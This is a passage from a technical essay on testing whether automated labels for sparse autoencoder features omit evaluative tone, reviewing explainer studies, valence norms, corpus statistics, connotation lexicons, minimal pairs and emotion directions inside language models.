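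Three researchers with one to three years of experience in interpretability each worked with the system for about two hours. They first looked for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily. They then judged whether the labels of the remaining features matched the activating examples, and looked for the reason when they didn't. "Missed Syntax" meant the labels left out a shared pattern in the form of the words, such as a prefix. "Missed Context" meant they left out a shared topic, domain or tone. "Noisy Activation" meant the examples had no coherent pattern to describe.

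Two hours is too short to read 16,384 sets of examples, so each expert gave a final category to about 90 features by hand, and a classifier trained on that expert's decisions categorized the rest.

| Expert | "Missed Context" by hand | "Missed Context" in total | "Noisy Activation" in total | "Well-Explained" in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 731 | 7,123 | 8,403 |
| Second | 3 | 243 | 7,369 | 7,567 |
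| Third | 2 | 590 | 7,613 | 7,319 |

The totals for "Missed Context" are between 1.5% and 4.5% of all features, but they rest on two or three examples per expert. The classifier also had no access to the text, only to 11 numbers per feature that summarised the label scores, the agreement among the three labels and the pattern of activation. If the scores barely change when a label omits tone, the classifier had little chance of detecting the omission.

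To check the results, a DECODE researcher and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 separately categorised the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. The researcher then settled the final categories, and only 11 features (about 5%) ended up under "Missed Context". The system had chosen many of the 233 because they were typical or hard to classify, so the figure can't be applied to the whole SAE.

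Kim and colleagues also measured how well the experts' categories matched this set, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight. The categories assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while those assigned by the classifier scored only 0.23 to 0.29. They conclude that the system can't reliably distinguish "Missed Context" from "Missed Syntax" in individual features.

They are more confident in another result, on which all three experts agreed. Between 84% and 89% of the features with some failure fell under "Noisy Activation", so the usual problem was the SAE rather than the explainer. A better prompt would not help with these features, though some of them might have a pattern the experts missed. If a feature were active on disapproval of any kind, its examples might include a bad hotel, a rude politician and a boring film, and an expert looking for a shared topic could take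 them for noise.

The figures for "Missed Context" could overestimate missing evaluation because they also include topic and domain, which may account for most of the cases. They could also underestimate it, because an expert who read the examples of the invented feature alongside the label "the verb cause" might well call it "Well-Explained", since every example fits. The third expert asked for a way to type in new text and see whether a feature became active. Testing the sentence "the news caused delight" this way would have exposed the omission.

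### Features that stay inactive on similar text

Another way to look for missing information is to write new text that resembles the activating examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples per feature and had it write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

They sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE trained on a smaller Gemma model, and kept the 2,061 that were active often enough and stayed active when the passages were cut short. Of these, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9. But 82 of those, or about 6%, responded to no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth.

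People who didn't know where each text came from judged that 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature were indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating examples. So a feature can have a good label and still fail to activate on many texts that fit the label and that a human reader would include.

Low sensitivity can have causes other than missing evaluation. Some features have gaps that follow no concept, for instance because a more specific feature takes over in certain cases. The invented "cause" feature, by contrast, would probably get a high sensitivity score, because GPT-4.1-mini would read 15 passages about harm and write ten more about harm, and the feature would be active on all of them.

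In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues added the automated label to the examples in the prompt, and the resulting texts activated the feature less often. After inspecting samples, they attributed this to labels that were too general. The same comparison could test for missing evaluation, by writing texts from the label alone and checking whether they lack the tone of the activating examples. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues measured how often labels omit evaluation.

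### Whether language models notice evaluation

An explainer can only label an attitude that it detects in the passages. Linguists have tested language models on the related task of marking evaluative expressions in a text according to appraisal theory. The theory, developed by James Martin and Peter White, divides attitudes into affect (feelings), judgement (of people's behaviour) and appreciation (of things).

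Imamović, Deilen and colleagues (2024), in *Using ChatGPT for Annotation of Attitude within the Appraisal Theory*, had GPT-4 Turbo, then the newest ChatGPT model, mark evaluative expressions in 11 TED talk transcripts. A trained linguist agreed that 360 of the 381 expressions it marked were evaluative, a precision of 94%. In five of the talks, the linguist also looked for expressions the model had missed. The model had found 177 and missed 485, a recall of only 27%. One expression it missed was "stagnated", in a sentence about people who felt that science had made no progress since the seventeenth century.

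Part of the trouble was the length of the TED talks. The model returned around 30 evaluative expressions per talk regardless of how many there were, and it returned more when Imamović and colleagues divided the talks into parts. Dividing the talk on education into three parts raised the number from 35 to 107, although the larger figure includes mistakes. Explainers are given much shorter passages, which should help. But the prompt for the talks asked for evaluative expressions and explained the categories, while an explainer has to identify evaluation without being asked to.

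The result is now mainly of historical interest, because Imamović and colleagues ran their tests in November 2023 and language models have improved greatly since. In *Appraisal Analysis and AI Chatbots* (2025), Križan and Barbič compared Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude with a human analyst and still found notable differences as well as similarities. Their study used only one text, so it can't provide an error rate for newer models either.

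A model that finds every evaluative expression could still write an incomplete label. It would also have to detect that the evaluation recurs across the 40 passages, determine that it recurs more often than expected for the topic, and rank it as important enough for a short description. Recall on single texts measures only whether the model finds the expressions.

### Explainers trained for the job

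Two recent systems label features without using activating examples. They add a feature's decoder vector to a language model's residual stream and train the model to describe the vector. In principle, such a model could detect an evaluative component of the vector that a summary of passages would leave out, but whether it learns to mention that component depends on the training.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, begin by training their model to reproduce labels from Neuronpedia, so it starts with whatever those labels omit. In the next stage it writes several candidate labels for each new feature. Another language model writes texts that fit each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces:

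s(e) = max a_t

where e is the candidate label and a_t is the activation of the feature on text t. Further training then makes high-scoring labels more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. He and colleagues carry out this stage twice.

The score contains no term for tone, so a label gains from mentioning tone only if that leads to a higher activation. For the invented feature it might make no difference. Suppose the second model writes five texts for "the verb cause", and each has an 80% chance of being about harm, as in the corpus. The chance that at least one of them activates the feature is

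1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97%

and one is enough, because only the highest activation counts. The more precise label would raise this to 100%. If the score were the average activation instead, the first label would get about 80% of what the second one gets, and the training would favour the mention of harm.

The outcome could be different for a feature that is active only on complaints about airlines. A language model asked for texts about airlines might write five neutral sentences about routes and tickets, none of which would activate the feature. The label "complaints about airlines" would then score much higher. So this kind of training is most likely to add tone to a label when the tone is unusual for the topic, and least likely when the tone is typical of the word, as with "cause".

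He and colleagues report clear gains in general accuracy. On one layer of Gemma-2-9B, 46% of attempts to activate a feature with text based on their labels succeeded, compared with 21% for the default Neuronpedia labels and 40% for labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for the site. In an example from a Llama model, GPT-5 had labeled a feature on Neuronpedia as responding to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", while their own model labeled it as responding to film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence with several such titles strongly activated the feature, and an ordinary sentence with verbs like "checks" and "signs" did not activate it at all. GPT-5's label had left out an emotional word. But the words in a film title needn't express anyone's disapproval, so the example shows that activation scores can help recover a missing word, not that they can recover an attitude.

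*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) relies on Neuronpedia labels throughout. A language model first filters the labels by how coherent the examples are, how specific the label is and how well the examples support it. The explainer then learns to reproduce the labels that pass. Meng and colleagues score the explainer by how often a language model judges its new label to agree with the one on Neuronpedia. Their best version scored between 52% and 81%, depending on the set of features.

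If the Neuronpedia label omits the tone, the explainer learns to omit it too. The evaluation would count the resulting label as correct, and might count a more complete label as a disagreement. Meng and colleagues warn that their system may inherit errors from its training labels, and that agreement with them doesn't establish that a description is right.

One of their demonstrations suggests that the method could nevertheless produce labels that express an attitude towards a topic. When they added the vectors of two features, one labelled "love and enthusiasm" and the other "coffee and its contexts", the explainer wrote "love of coffee". This was a selected example, and each feature contributed half of the combined vector. The evaluative part of a single decoder vector could be much smaller, and the explainer might then describe only the topic.

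## Testing the texts that activate a feature

An explainer can miss a feature's evaluative meaning even when the passages it is given show that meaning. Researchers can instead measure it directly in the passages, using methods that corpus linguists and psychologists developed for words. The results below come from studies of words and human readers, and it is an inference that the methods also work for features.

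### Lining up the passages

A concordance lists the places where a word occurs in a collection of texts, one to a line, with the word in the middle and its context on either side. Linguists read down the lines to find patterns that single sentences don't show. For a feature, the active token goes in the middle. Three lines for the invented "cause" feature might look like this:

| Before | Active token | After |
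|---|---|---|
| the damage that the storm | caused | along the coast |
| the distress these letters | caused | to the family |
| heavy smoking causes | cancer | in both sexes |

The lines should come from the full range of activation strengths, for instance 20 from each of ten bands, because the strongest examples alone can be misleading. Each line should also come from a different document, because otherwise one long, angry review could supply twenty lines that look like independent evidence.

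The researcher then removes the active token and judges only the words around it. Otherwise, a feature for "cancer" would look negative because of that one word, even if every passage was about a recovery.

Removing the active token can also remove evidence of evaluative meaning. In the last line of the table, "cancer" is both the active token and the bad outcome, so the remaining words are close to neutral. It therefore helps to build another concordance centred on the word in the label, here "cause", and to count a line as active if the feature responds anywhere in it.

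The few words on each side of a word do not always show its evaluative meaning. Dilts and Newman quote Partington's observation that the noun "dealings" seldom has an evaluative adjective beside it, although the wider context generally shows that something unattractive or dishonest is going on.

### Ratings from other people

Someone still has to decide which lines are favourable, and a researcher who expects a loading may well see one. Dilts and Newman avoided this problem by using judgements that other people had made for another purpose. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and two colleagues asked people to rate 20 concepts, including snow and sin, on 76 scales between opposite adjectives such as "kind" and "cruel". They calculated how strongly each scale correlated with the good–bad scale, and found correlations of 0.52 for kind–cruel and 0.50 for true–false.

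Dilts and Newman used these correlations as weights and counted how often each adjective came directly before a noun in the British National Corpus:

Prosody(n) = Σ wᵢ × p(aᵢ, n) / [p(aᵢ, n) + p(bᵢ, n)]

Here p(a, n) is the share of all uses of the adjective a that come directly before the noun n. In each pair of opposites, aᵢ is the adjective with the larger share and bᵢ is the other one. The weight wᵢ is the pair's correlation with good–bad, negated if aᵢ is the bad adjective.

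The shares correct for how common each adjective is. The corpus contains "good analogy" eight times and "bad analogy" twice, but "good" is more than five times as common as "bad" overall, so this pair lowers the score for "analogy". The noun's total score is −1.55. A third of that comes from a single "cruel analogy", because the corpus has no "kind analogy" to offset it. When counts are low, one occurrence can change a score this much.

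"Support" had the highest score of any noun, at 7.64. Among the lowest were "joke" (−3.26), "grin" (−3.19) and "laughter" (−2.69). Dilts and Newman checked these surprising cases by looking at all the adjectives used before them. Laughter is often hysterical, raucous or mocking, and "good joke" occurs 28 times, when about 68 would be expected by chance. But the 25 lowest nouns also included "head", "shoulder", "chest" and "leg", and those results are harder to believe. The method is better at finding candidates than at confirming them, and it covers only nouns and the adjectives directly before them.

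### The average valence of a word's contexts

Psychologists who study word recognition now have far more word ratings. In 2013, Warriner and colleagues published a list of valence norms (average ratings of single words by many people) for 13,915 English words, which 1,827 online workers rated on a scale from 1 to 9. Such norms are very consistent. *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages* (Toney-Wails and Caliskan, 2020) compared 381 words that appear on this list and two older ones, and found correlations of at least 0.97.

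In *It's all in the delivery* (2016), Bryor Snefjella and Victor Kuperman used norms to measure the contexts in which words appear. Dong, Mak and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Emotional Words, Emotional Contexts* on 103,541 stories by British children aged 7 to 13. For each occurrence of a word, they averaged the valence ratings of the five content words before it and the five after it, excluding the word itself. They skipped contexts with three or fewer rated words. A word's context valence is the average over all its occurrences.

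Context valence correlated with the word's own rating at 0.46 in the children's stories and 0.58 in the adult newsgroup posts that Snefjella and Kuperman had used. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in context valence that the ratings account for, about 21% and 34%. A researcher therefore has to measure a word's usual contexts rather than infer them from its rating.

The average context in the stories scored 5.69, well above the scale's midpoint of 5. A feature whose contexts average 5.4 would therefore be slightly negative relative to that corpus, even though it might look mildly positive.

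There is some evidence that people pick up on context valence. *Learning new words via reading* reports Snefjella and Kuperman's finding that it helps predict performance in deciding whether a string of letters is a word, even after controlling for the word's own valence. In *If You Don't Have Valence, Ask Your Neighbor*, Kuhlmann, Hofmann and Jacobs (2017) had 19 people classify 200 German words with near-neutral ratings as either "positive" or "negative". They chose "positive" 56% of the time for words whose ten strongest associates were mostly positive, and 34% of the time when the associates were mostly negative. The type of associates explained only a small part of the variation in responses.

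Only experiments with new words can show whether contexts create such associations. In *How emotion is learned*, Snefjella, Lana and Kuperman (2020) placed invented nouns such as "plurk" in short positive, negative or neutral passages. The new words took on the tone of their passages.

Dong and colleagues found less clear-cut results with 118 children, who met each of 15 invented adjectives in two short narratives. When the children later judged whether each word was positive, negative or neutral without seeing the narratives, they were right 37% of the time, against 33% for guessing. When they suggested meanings with a narrative on the screen, the meanings' ratings averaged 3.27 for negative narratives and 7.31 for positive ones. This gap is large, but the children may have been responding to the narrative rather than to anything they had learned about the word.

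The result also depends on which neighbouring words a researcher counts. Kuhlmann and colleagues list the German word "Gelächter" ("laughter") as a neutral word with positive associates, while Dilts and Newman gave the English word one of their lowest scores. The difference could come from the languages, but it could equally come from the method, because one study counted associates anywhere in the sentence and the other counted adjectives directly before the noun.

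Kuhlmann and colleagues also distinguished words with a mix of strongly positive and strongly negative associates from words with only bland associates, although both groups averaged about zero. A researcher testing a feature should likewise report both the mean and the spread of the context scores.

### Comparing a token with itself

To find a feature's own loading, a researcher can compare two sets of contexts for the same token:

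L_t = (mean context valence of token t where the feature is active) − (mean context valence of token t where the feature is silent)

Both sets contain the same word, so the words that usually appear near it affect both means, and their effect largely cancels out. The remaining difference is between the uses that activate the feature and the uses that don't. Passages that contain the word but don't activate the feature provide the baseline here. Label scoring needs the same kind of passage to expose a label that is too broad.

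The definition of loading given earlier subtracted the average of all passages that fit the label, including the active ones. The two versions are closely related. If a feature is active on a share p of the uses of a word, then

(active mean) − (mean of all uses) = (1 − p) × L_t

The invented feature was active on 80% of the uses of "cause" in the imaginary corpus. Its L_t is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.0, while the earlier measure gives 0.2 × −1.0 = −0.2. When a feature is active on most uses of a word, comparing those uses with the silent ones makes the loading easier to detect.

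A feature that is active on every use of "cause" has no contexts for that verb in which it is inactive, so L_t is undefined for it. That is reasonable, since any negativity in its contexts is due to the verb.

Many features are active on more than one word. For these, the researcher should calculate L_t for each token separately and then average the results, giving more weight to tokens on which the feature is active more often. Pooling all the tokens first could create a false loading. Suppose a feature is active on most uses of "caused" and few uses of "produced", regardless of the outcome. The active set would then contain mainly "caused" and the silent set mainly "produced", so the difference between the verbs would look like a loading of the feature.

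The two sets should also come from the same kinds of text. If a feature for "erupted" were active mostly in hard news and inactive mostly in sports reports, the comparison would measure the difference between the two kinds of reporting.

### Testing thousands of features

Suppose a researcher collects 200 active and 200 silent contexts for one token. The active contexts average 4.6 on the nine-point scale and the silent ones 5.4, and the scores in each set have a standard deviation of 0.8. The loading is −0.8. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance in sampling, is

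√(0.8²/200 + 0.8²/200) = 0.08

The difference is ten times its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.96 to −0.64. For a single feature chosen in advance, this would leave little doubt that the contexts differ.

But an SAE has thousands of features. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for one in twenty features that have no loading. If none of the 16,384 features in an SAE had a loading, testing them all would still flag about

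0.05 × 16,384 ≈ 819

A researcher who published the most striking of these with a few well-chosen examples could make a convincing case for a pattern that doesn't exist.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each feature must then be significant at about 0.000003, which requires a difference of 4.67 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.08, the loading must be at least 0.37 points in either direction. The invented case easily meets this threshold, but a real loading of 0.3 would usually go undetected.

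The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged features. The researcher sorts the features by p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no loading. The procedure then finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than

0.05 × k / 16,384

and flags the first k features. If k turned out to be 500, the cutoff would be about 0.0015, or a loading of 0.25 points with the same standard error. No more than about 25 of the 500 should be false alarms. This suits a search for candidates, since the researcher can test the 500 again with new texts.

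A permutation test avoids assumptions about how the scores are distributed. The researcher shuffles the marks "active" and "silent" among the 400 contexts many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. Toney-Wails and Caliskan use a related test for single words, shuffling the pleasant and unpleasant words that serve as reference points. The Bonferroni correction makes the test slow, because reaching a significance level of 0.000003 takes at least 327,680 shuffles per feature.

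A loading can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 2,000 contexts in each set, the standard error falls to about 0.025, and a difference of 0.12 points would be significant even after the Bonferroni correction, though few readers would notice it. A researcher should decide beforehand how large a loading has to be to count.

### Scoring by association

Norms are only one way to score a context. Turney and Littman, in *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, start from seven positive words, including "good" and "excellent", and seven negative ones, including "bad" and "nasty". A word's score depends on how strongly it is associated with each group:

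score(word) = Σ PMI(word, positive word) − Σ PMI(word, negative word)

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [p(a and b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Pointwise mutual information is 0 if the words are unrelated and 1 if they occur together twice as often as chance predicts. A researcher could adapt the method to a feature by counting how often the fourteen words occur near a token when the feature is active and when it is inactive.

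Turney and Littman tested their scores on 3,596 words that an existing dictionary classed as positive or negative. With a search engine covering roughly a hundred billion words of text, they classified 82.8% correctly, and over 95% when they left out the half with the weakest scores. With a corpus of ten million words, accuracy fell to 61%, compared with 55% for answering "negative" every time. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations over ten million tokens, so a feature test on that scale would probably have far too little text for this method. Norms need less text because most passages contain several rated words, while few contain any of the method's fourteen reference words.

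Word embeddings, which represent words as vectors based on the contexts they occur in, make association measures less dependent on exact matches. Toney-Wails and Caliskan scored words by whether their vectors lay closer to 25 pleasant words or to 25 unpleasant ones, and the scores correlated at 0.88 with human ratings of 399 words. This is impressive, but agreement with ratings is not quite what a search for hidden loadings needs, since the interesting words are those whose usage and ratings differ. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes a known weakness of embeddings: opposites such as "good" and "bad" can have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts.

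### Who is blaming whom

An average over words does not capture who did what. "The senator attacked the mayor" and "the mayor attacked the senator" contain the same words, so they get the same score even though the aggressor is different.

Connotation frames record this kind of information for verbs. *Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015) gives the example "x violated y", which presents x as an antagonist and y as a victim, and implies that y is valuable, has been harmed and is unhappy about it. Similarly, "suffer" implies sympathy for the person who suffers and a negative view of the thing suffered, while a count of unpleasant words would show only that the passage is grim.

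Rashkin and colleagues also found that right-leaning news sources often made Barack Obama the subject of "attack" and "criticize", while left-leaning sources made him the object. A feature that was active on Obama in only one of these roles would clearly be evaluative, but valence norms could fail to show this at all.

Online workers annotated each of the 1,000 most frequent verbs 15 times. They seldom gave opposite answers, but they often disagreed about whether a verb was neutral, and agreement corrected for chance was low (0.25, where 1 is perfect). The best model predicted the labels of new verbs with 68% accuracy. Frames also apply only where a verb links a subject and an object. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) notes that this restriction excludes much of the text about the groups it studies, and it adds a broader measure, the average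 valence of the 500 words whose embeddings are closest to that of the group's name.

A connotation lexicon gives some of the same information about nouns and adjectives that frames give about verbs. Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations*, combined existing word lists to label words for social value, politeness, impact, factuality, sentiment and emotional associations. These categories could help describe a loading more precisely than "negative" does. For example, a feature's contexts might be rude but not sad.

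Across the four categories that human annotators checked, the lexicon's labels matched the annotators' majority judgement 64% of the time on average. In most mismatches, only one of the two labels was neutral. The annotators gave 68% of words a label other than neutral, compared with 56% in the lexicon. A researcher using the lexicon would therefore be more likely to miss mild evaluation than to find it where there is none.

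### Where the scores go wrong

All these methods look up words without fully interpreting the passage, so they make predictable errors. Most of the errors in the table are inferred from how the methods work.

| Problem | Valence norms | Association | Connotation frames | Connotation lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "not a disaster" scores as a disaster | "not bad" counts as "bad" | "did not violate" gets the frame of "violate" | "not selfish" gets the label of "selfish" |
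| Irony | take praise literally | takes praise literally | take the verb literally | takes praise literally |
| Register | one rating for every kind of text | scores reflect the corpus behind them | one frame per verb | one label for all senses of a word |
| Unpleasant topic | a loving obituary scores as negative | the same | can show sympathy, if a suitable verb is present | "cancer" keeps its label whatever the attitude |
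| Prosodic words rated neutral | "cause" counts as neutral | can detect the bad company of "cause", given enough text | depend on what annotators notice | tends towards neutral |

Turney and Littman give examples of these errors. One bank customer recommended a bank to anyone who would enjoy "a stranger's warm, sweaty hands in your pockets". The sentence scored 0.15, higher than two of the three sentences from positive reviews, largely because of "warm". The word "unpredictable" is a criticism of a car's steering but may be praise for a film's plot. Favourable film reviews also contain many negative words, because they describe unpleasant scenes. Turney and Littman suggest filtering out descriptive sentences before scoring the rest.

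Subtracting the silent contexts partly corrects for this. If writers negate evaluative words equally often in both sets, the loading will be too small but usually have the right sign. Errors that affect one set more than the other are more serious. For instance, a feature that is active only on sarcastic praise would have many words like "warm" and "brilliant" in its active contexts, so the norms would give it a positive loading.

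Words like "cause" pose a different problem because they add nothing to the score when they appear beside the active token. Scoring each surrounding word by its context valence instead of its rating would make "cause" count as negative, but it would also wrongly make "soothe" and "alleviate" count as negative.

Scoring whole passages avoids some of these problems. Dong and colleagues used BERT, an early language model that takes the whole sentence into account, and 19 adult raters to check the tone of the narratives for their experiment. Both methods separated the positive, neutral and negative narratives. A current language model could rate thousands of passages for a feature. Its input shouldn't show which passages activated the feature, and people should rate a sample to check the model's ratings, particularly of ironic passages.

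### Changing only the evaluation

Even a perfect score for tone would not show whether the feature responds to the evaluation or to something that goes with it, such as an unpleasant topic. A researcher can find out by writing a minimal pair, which here means a favourable and an unfavourable version of a passage that are otherwise identical, and comparing the feature's activation on the same token in both.

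Allaway and McKeown contrast "the people opposed gun control" with "the selfish people opposed gun control", where one added word reveals the writer's attitude. Replacing a word tests a feature better than adding one, because any extra adjective might change the activation. A researcher could compare "the selfish people" with "the principled people", and include "the local people" to see how much the activation varies when the adjective expresses no attitude.

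The evaluative word has to come before the token that the researcher measures. A feature that is active on "gun" can respond to "selfish" in "the selfish people opposed gun control", but not in "the people who opposed gun control were selfish", because the activation on "gun" depends only on that token and the text before it.

Near-synonyms are useful because they change the attitude while keeping most of the meaning. In Allaway and McKeown's lexicon, 74% of 2,216 synonym pairs had different labels in at least one category. "Persistent" and "relentless", for example, have opposite labels for social value. Opposite labels are uncommon, since most of the differences were between a neutral label and a non-neutral one.

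Pairs of negated sentences can show whether a feature responds to an attitude or just to words. In the pair "the food never disappoints on this airline" and "the food never satisfies on this airline", the favourable sentence contains the unpleasant word. A feature that is more active on "airline" after "never disappoints" is probably responding to the word "disappoints", while one that is more active after "never satisfies" is probably responding to the criticism.

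One pair is weak evidence, because any change of wording can shift an activation. Suppose a researcher writes 50 pairs and the feature is more active on the unfavourable version in 40 of them. If the evaluation made no difference, a count of 40 or more would occur about once in 84,000 experiments, a p-value of about 0.000012. This is well below 0.0001, the Bonferroni threshold for testing 500 candidates from the corpus test.

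A feature may stay inactive on sentences written for a test, as some did in the experiments by Tian and colleagues. If the feature activates on neither sentence in a pair, the pair provides no evidence either way, and the researcher should try again with sentences adapted from real activating passages.

The two tests can also give different results, which can help in choosing a label. If the airline feature had a loading of −0.8 in the corpus but responded equally to the furious and the grateful passenger, "airline delays" would be a better label than "complaints about airlines".

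## Testing the feature's direction inside the model

Corpus tests measure the passages around a feature, but not what its decoder vector adds to the residual stream. To look for evaluative meaning in that vector, a researcher can build a valence direction and measure how closely the two align. Several groups have built and tested valence directions, but using them to find evaluative meaning that a label leaves out is an inference from that work.

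### Building a valence direction

The simplest recipe is a subtraction. The researcher runs the model on positive and negative passages, records the residual stream after one layer, and averages each group:

v = (mean activation on positive passages) − (mean activation on negative passages)

Anything equally common in both groups cancels out. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, did this in small models with short film reviews that differed only in an adjective and a verb, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" against "horrible" and "hated". They also found a direction with each of four other methods, such as training a classifier, and compared the five directions by their cosines. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the first layer of GPT-2, the cosines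 ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so the choice of method made only a moderate difference.

Outside such uniform sentences, the two groups never match perfectly. This matters because a few directions account for most of the variation in a model's activity on text of any tone. Suppose the two averages differ by 1 unit along true valence and, by accident, by 5 units along one of these directions. Subtracting one average from the other then gives a vector whose cosine with true valence is only 1/√26, or about 0.2.

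The usual remedy is to run the model on neutral text, find the principal components of its activations (the directions along which they vary most), and remove those from v:

ṽ = v − (v · u₁)u₁ − … − (v · u_k)u_k

Here u₁ to u_k are the components, each with length 1. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured how much the correction can matter. In the layer they studied in a small Qwen model, a single component explained over 99% of the variance in neutral text. They built one valence direction from texts labelled with emotions and another from positive and negative film reviews. The cosine between the two was 0.04 before the correction, which made them look unrelated, and 0.60 after it.

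The correction could also remove real evaluative meaning if the neutral text varies in tone. Khan and colleagues raise this risk and found that corrected emotion directions did not predict sentiment any better than raw ones, so it makes sense to test a feature against both the raw and corrected directions.

### Anthropic's emotion vectors

The most detailed example comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in total. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances. Every emotion had the same topics, such as a delayed flight and a rejected scholarship application,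 so the effect of topic should largely cancel out.

They then ran the same model on the stories and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token of each story onwards, since the emotion should be apparent by then. They subtracted the average over all emotions from each emotion's average to get that emotion's vector. They also took neutral conversations between a person and an AI assistant, found enough principal components to explain half the variance, and removed those components from every vector.

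The result is 171 emotion vectors, whose first principal component is close to a single valence direction. It runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and it correlated at 0.81 with the pleasantness ratings people had given 45 of the emotions in an earlier study. The separate vectors could add detail. For example, two features might be equally negative, but if one aligns with "contemptuous" and the other with "sad", only the first would suggest blame.

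Such vectors could just respond to emotional words. To check, Sofroniew and colleagues used the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous amounts. The vectors' activity just before the assistant's reply changed with the dose. In a second version, a user who has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg feels great, has no more pain and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The early layers showed no clear difference at the digit. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, and the gap was largest just before the reply.

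Valence norms would give the two messages the same score, probably a favourable one because of "great". The emotion vectors responded to the danger, although recognising it depended on one digit and on knowing what the drug does. These demonstrations used only a couple of prompts, so they don't establish how reliably the vectors do this. Adding the vectors to the residual stream also changed the model's behaviour, so their role is causal as well as descriptive.

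*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-27B with 205,200 new stories. The main axis again followed valence, with a correlation of 0.72. But the same method gave a correlation of 0.48 on the model's static token vectors, before any layer had processed them. A good part of the valence axis therefore reflects which words occur in happy and unhappy stories. The model computes the rest from context, and the Tylenol result depends on that part.

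### Nine emotions instead of sentiment labels

Far less text may be enough. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) used about 50 short paragraphs for each of nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, joy, inspiration, tenderness and neutral. The method averages the residual stream at the last token within each category and takes the first principal component of the nine averages. It requires someone to choose the categories, but not to mark any text as positive or negative.

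On film reviews, the resulting axis ranked a random positive sentence above a random negative one 77% of the time in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A classifier trained on 6,920 labelled sentences scored 83%. The paragraphs are essential, since an axis built from the nine category names alone did no better than chance. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports a control for a nine-emotion axis of this kind, in which the content words of the stories were replaced with invented ones while the grammar was kept. This lowered the score from above 83% to about 52%, so the axis must come from the meaning of the stories rather than their format.

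However, the first principal component may not represent valence. When Radwan applied this method to a model of brain recordings, joy and fear fell on the same side, which suggests that the axis tracked intensity instead. The method also doesn't determine which end is positive. A researcher should check the axis on sentences with known valence ratings before comparing a feature with it.

### Evaluation stored at commas and names

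A model can store the tone of a passage at tokens that have no tone of their own. Tigges and colleagues showed this with Pythia-2.8b, an open model, by having it classify one-sentence film reviews. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. They then ablated the sentiment direction, which means removing it from the residual stream as the model runs:

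h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here v has length 1. Ablating v at every token and layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Ablating v only at the commas reduced accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the loss from ablating it everywhere. Ablating random directions changed the result by less than 1%.

In another experiment, the model read about one character who loves parties and another who hates them, then predicted how one of them would feel about an invitation. Tigges and colleagues replaced the information stored at the two commas with information from a story with the opposite preferences. This weakened the correct prediction by 37%, about as much as replacing the phrases before the commas (38%). The model also stored information about sentiment at the character's name when the name was repeated. When the researchers inserted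 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each preference, the full stops became 15% more important than the phrases they ended.

Later work extends this to larger models. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from someone whose marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, followed by the same sentence about an anniversary party. In early layers, the "happy" vector's activation differed between the two versions mainly at "hard" and "good". In late layers, the difference continued through the identical sentence about the party. Hollowell found that at least 52% of the emotion vectors in Gemma peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. When a document contained the vector's emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Hollowell treats these peaks as a confound because a strong reading on a neutral token could be stored emotion or an artefact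 of the method.

This is a problem for labels. Suppose a feature is active only on commas that follow a complaint. The explainer is given passages with those commas marked, and "commas after a clause" would fit all of them. Random inactive passages also contain commas, so detection might show that the label is too broad, but the explainer would have little evidence that the missing condition is disapproval. That condition could be found by using valence norms to compare the text before active and inactive commas, or by comparing the feature's decoder vector with a valence direction.

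### The cosine between a feature and valence

The test itself is one line of arithmetic:

cos(d, v) = (d · v) / (‖d‖ ‖v‖)

Here d is the decoder vector and v is the valence direction. A negative cosine means the feature adds some negativity whenever it is active. The squared cosine is the share of d's squared length that lies along v.

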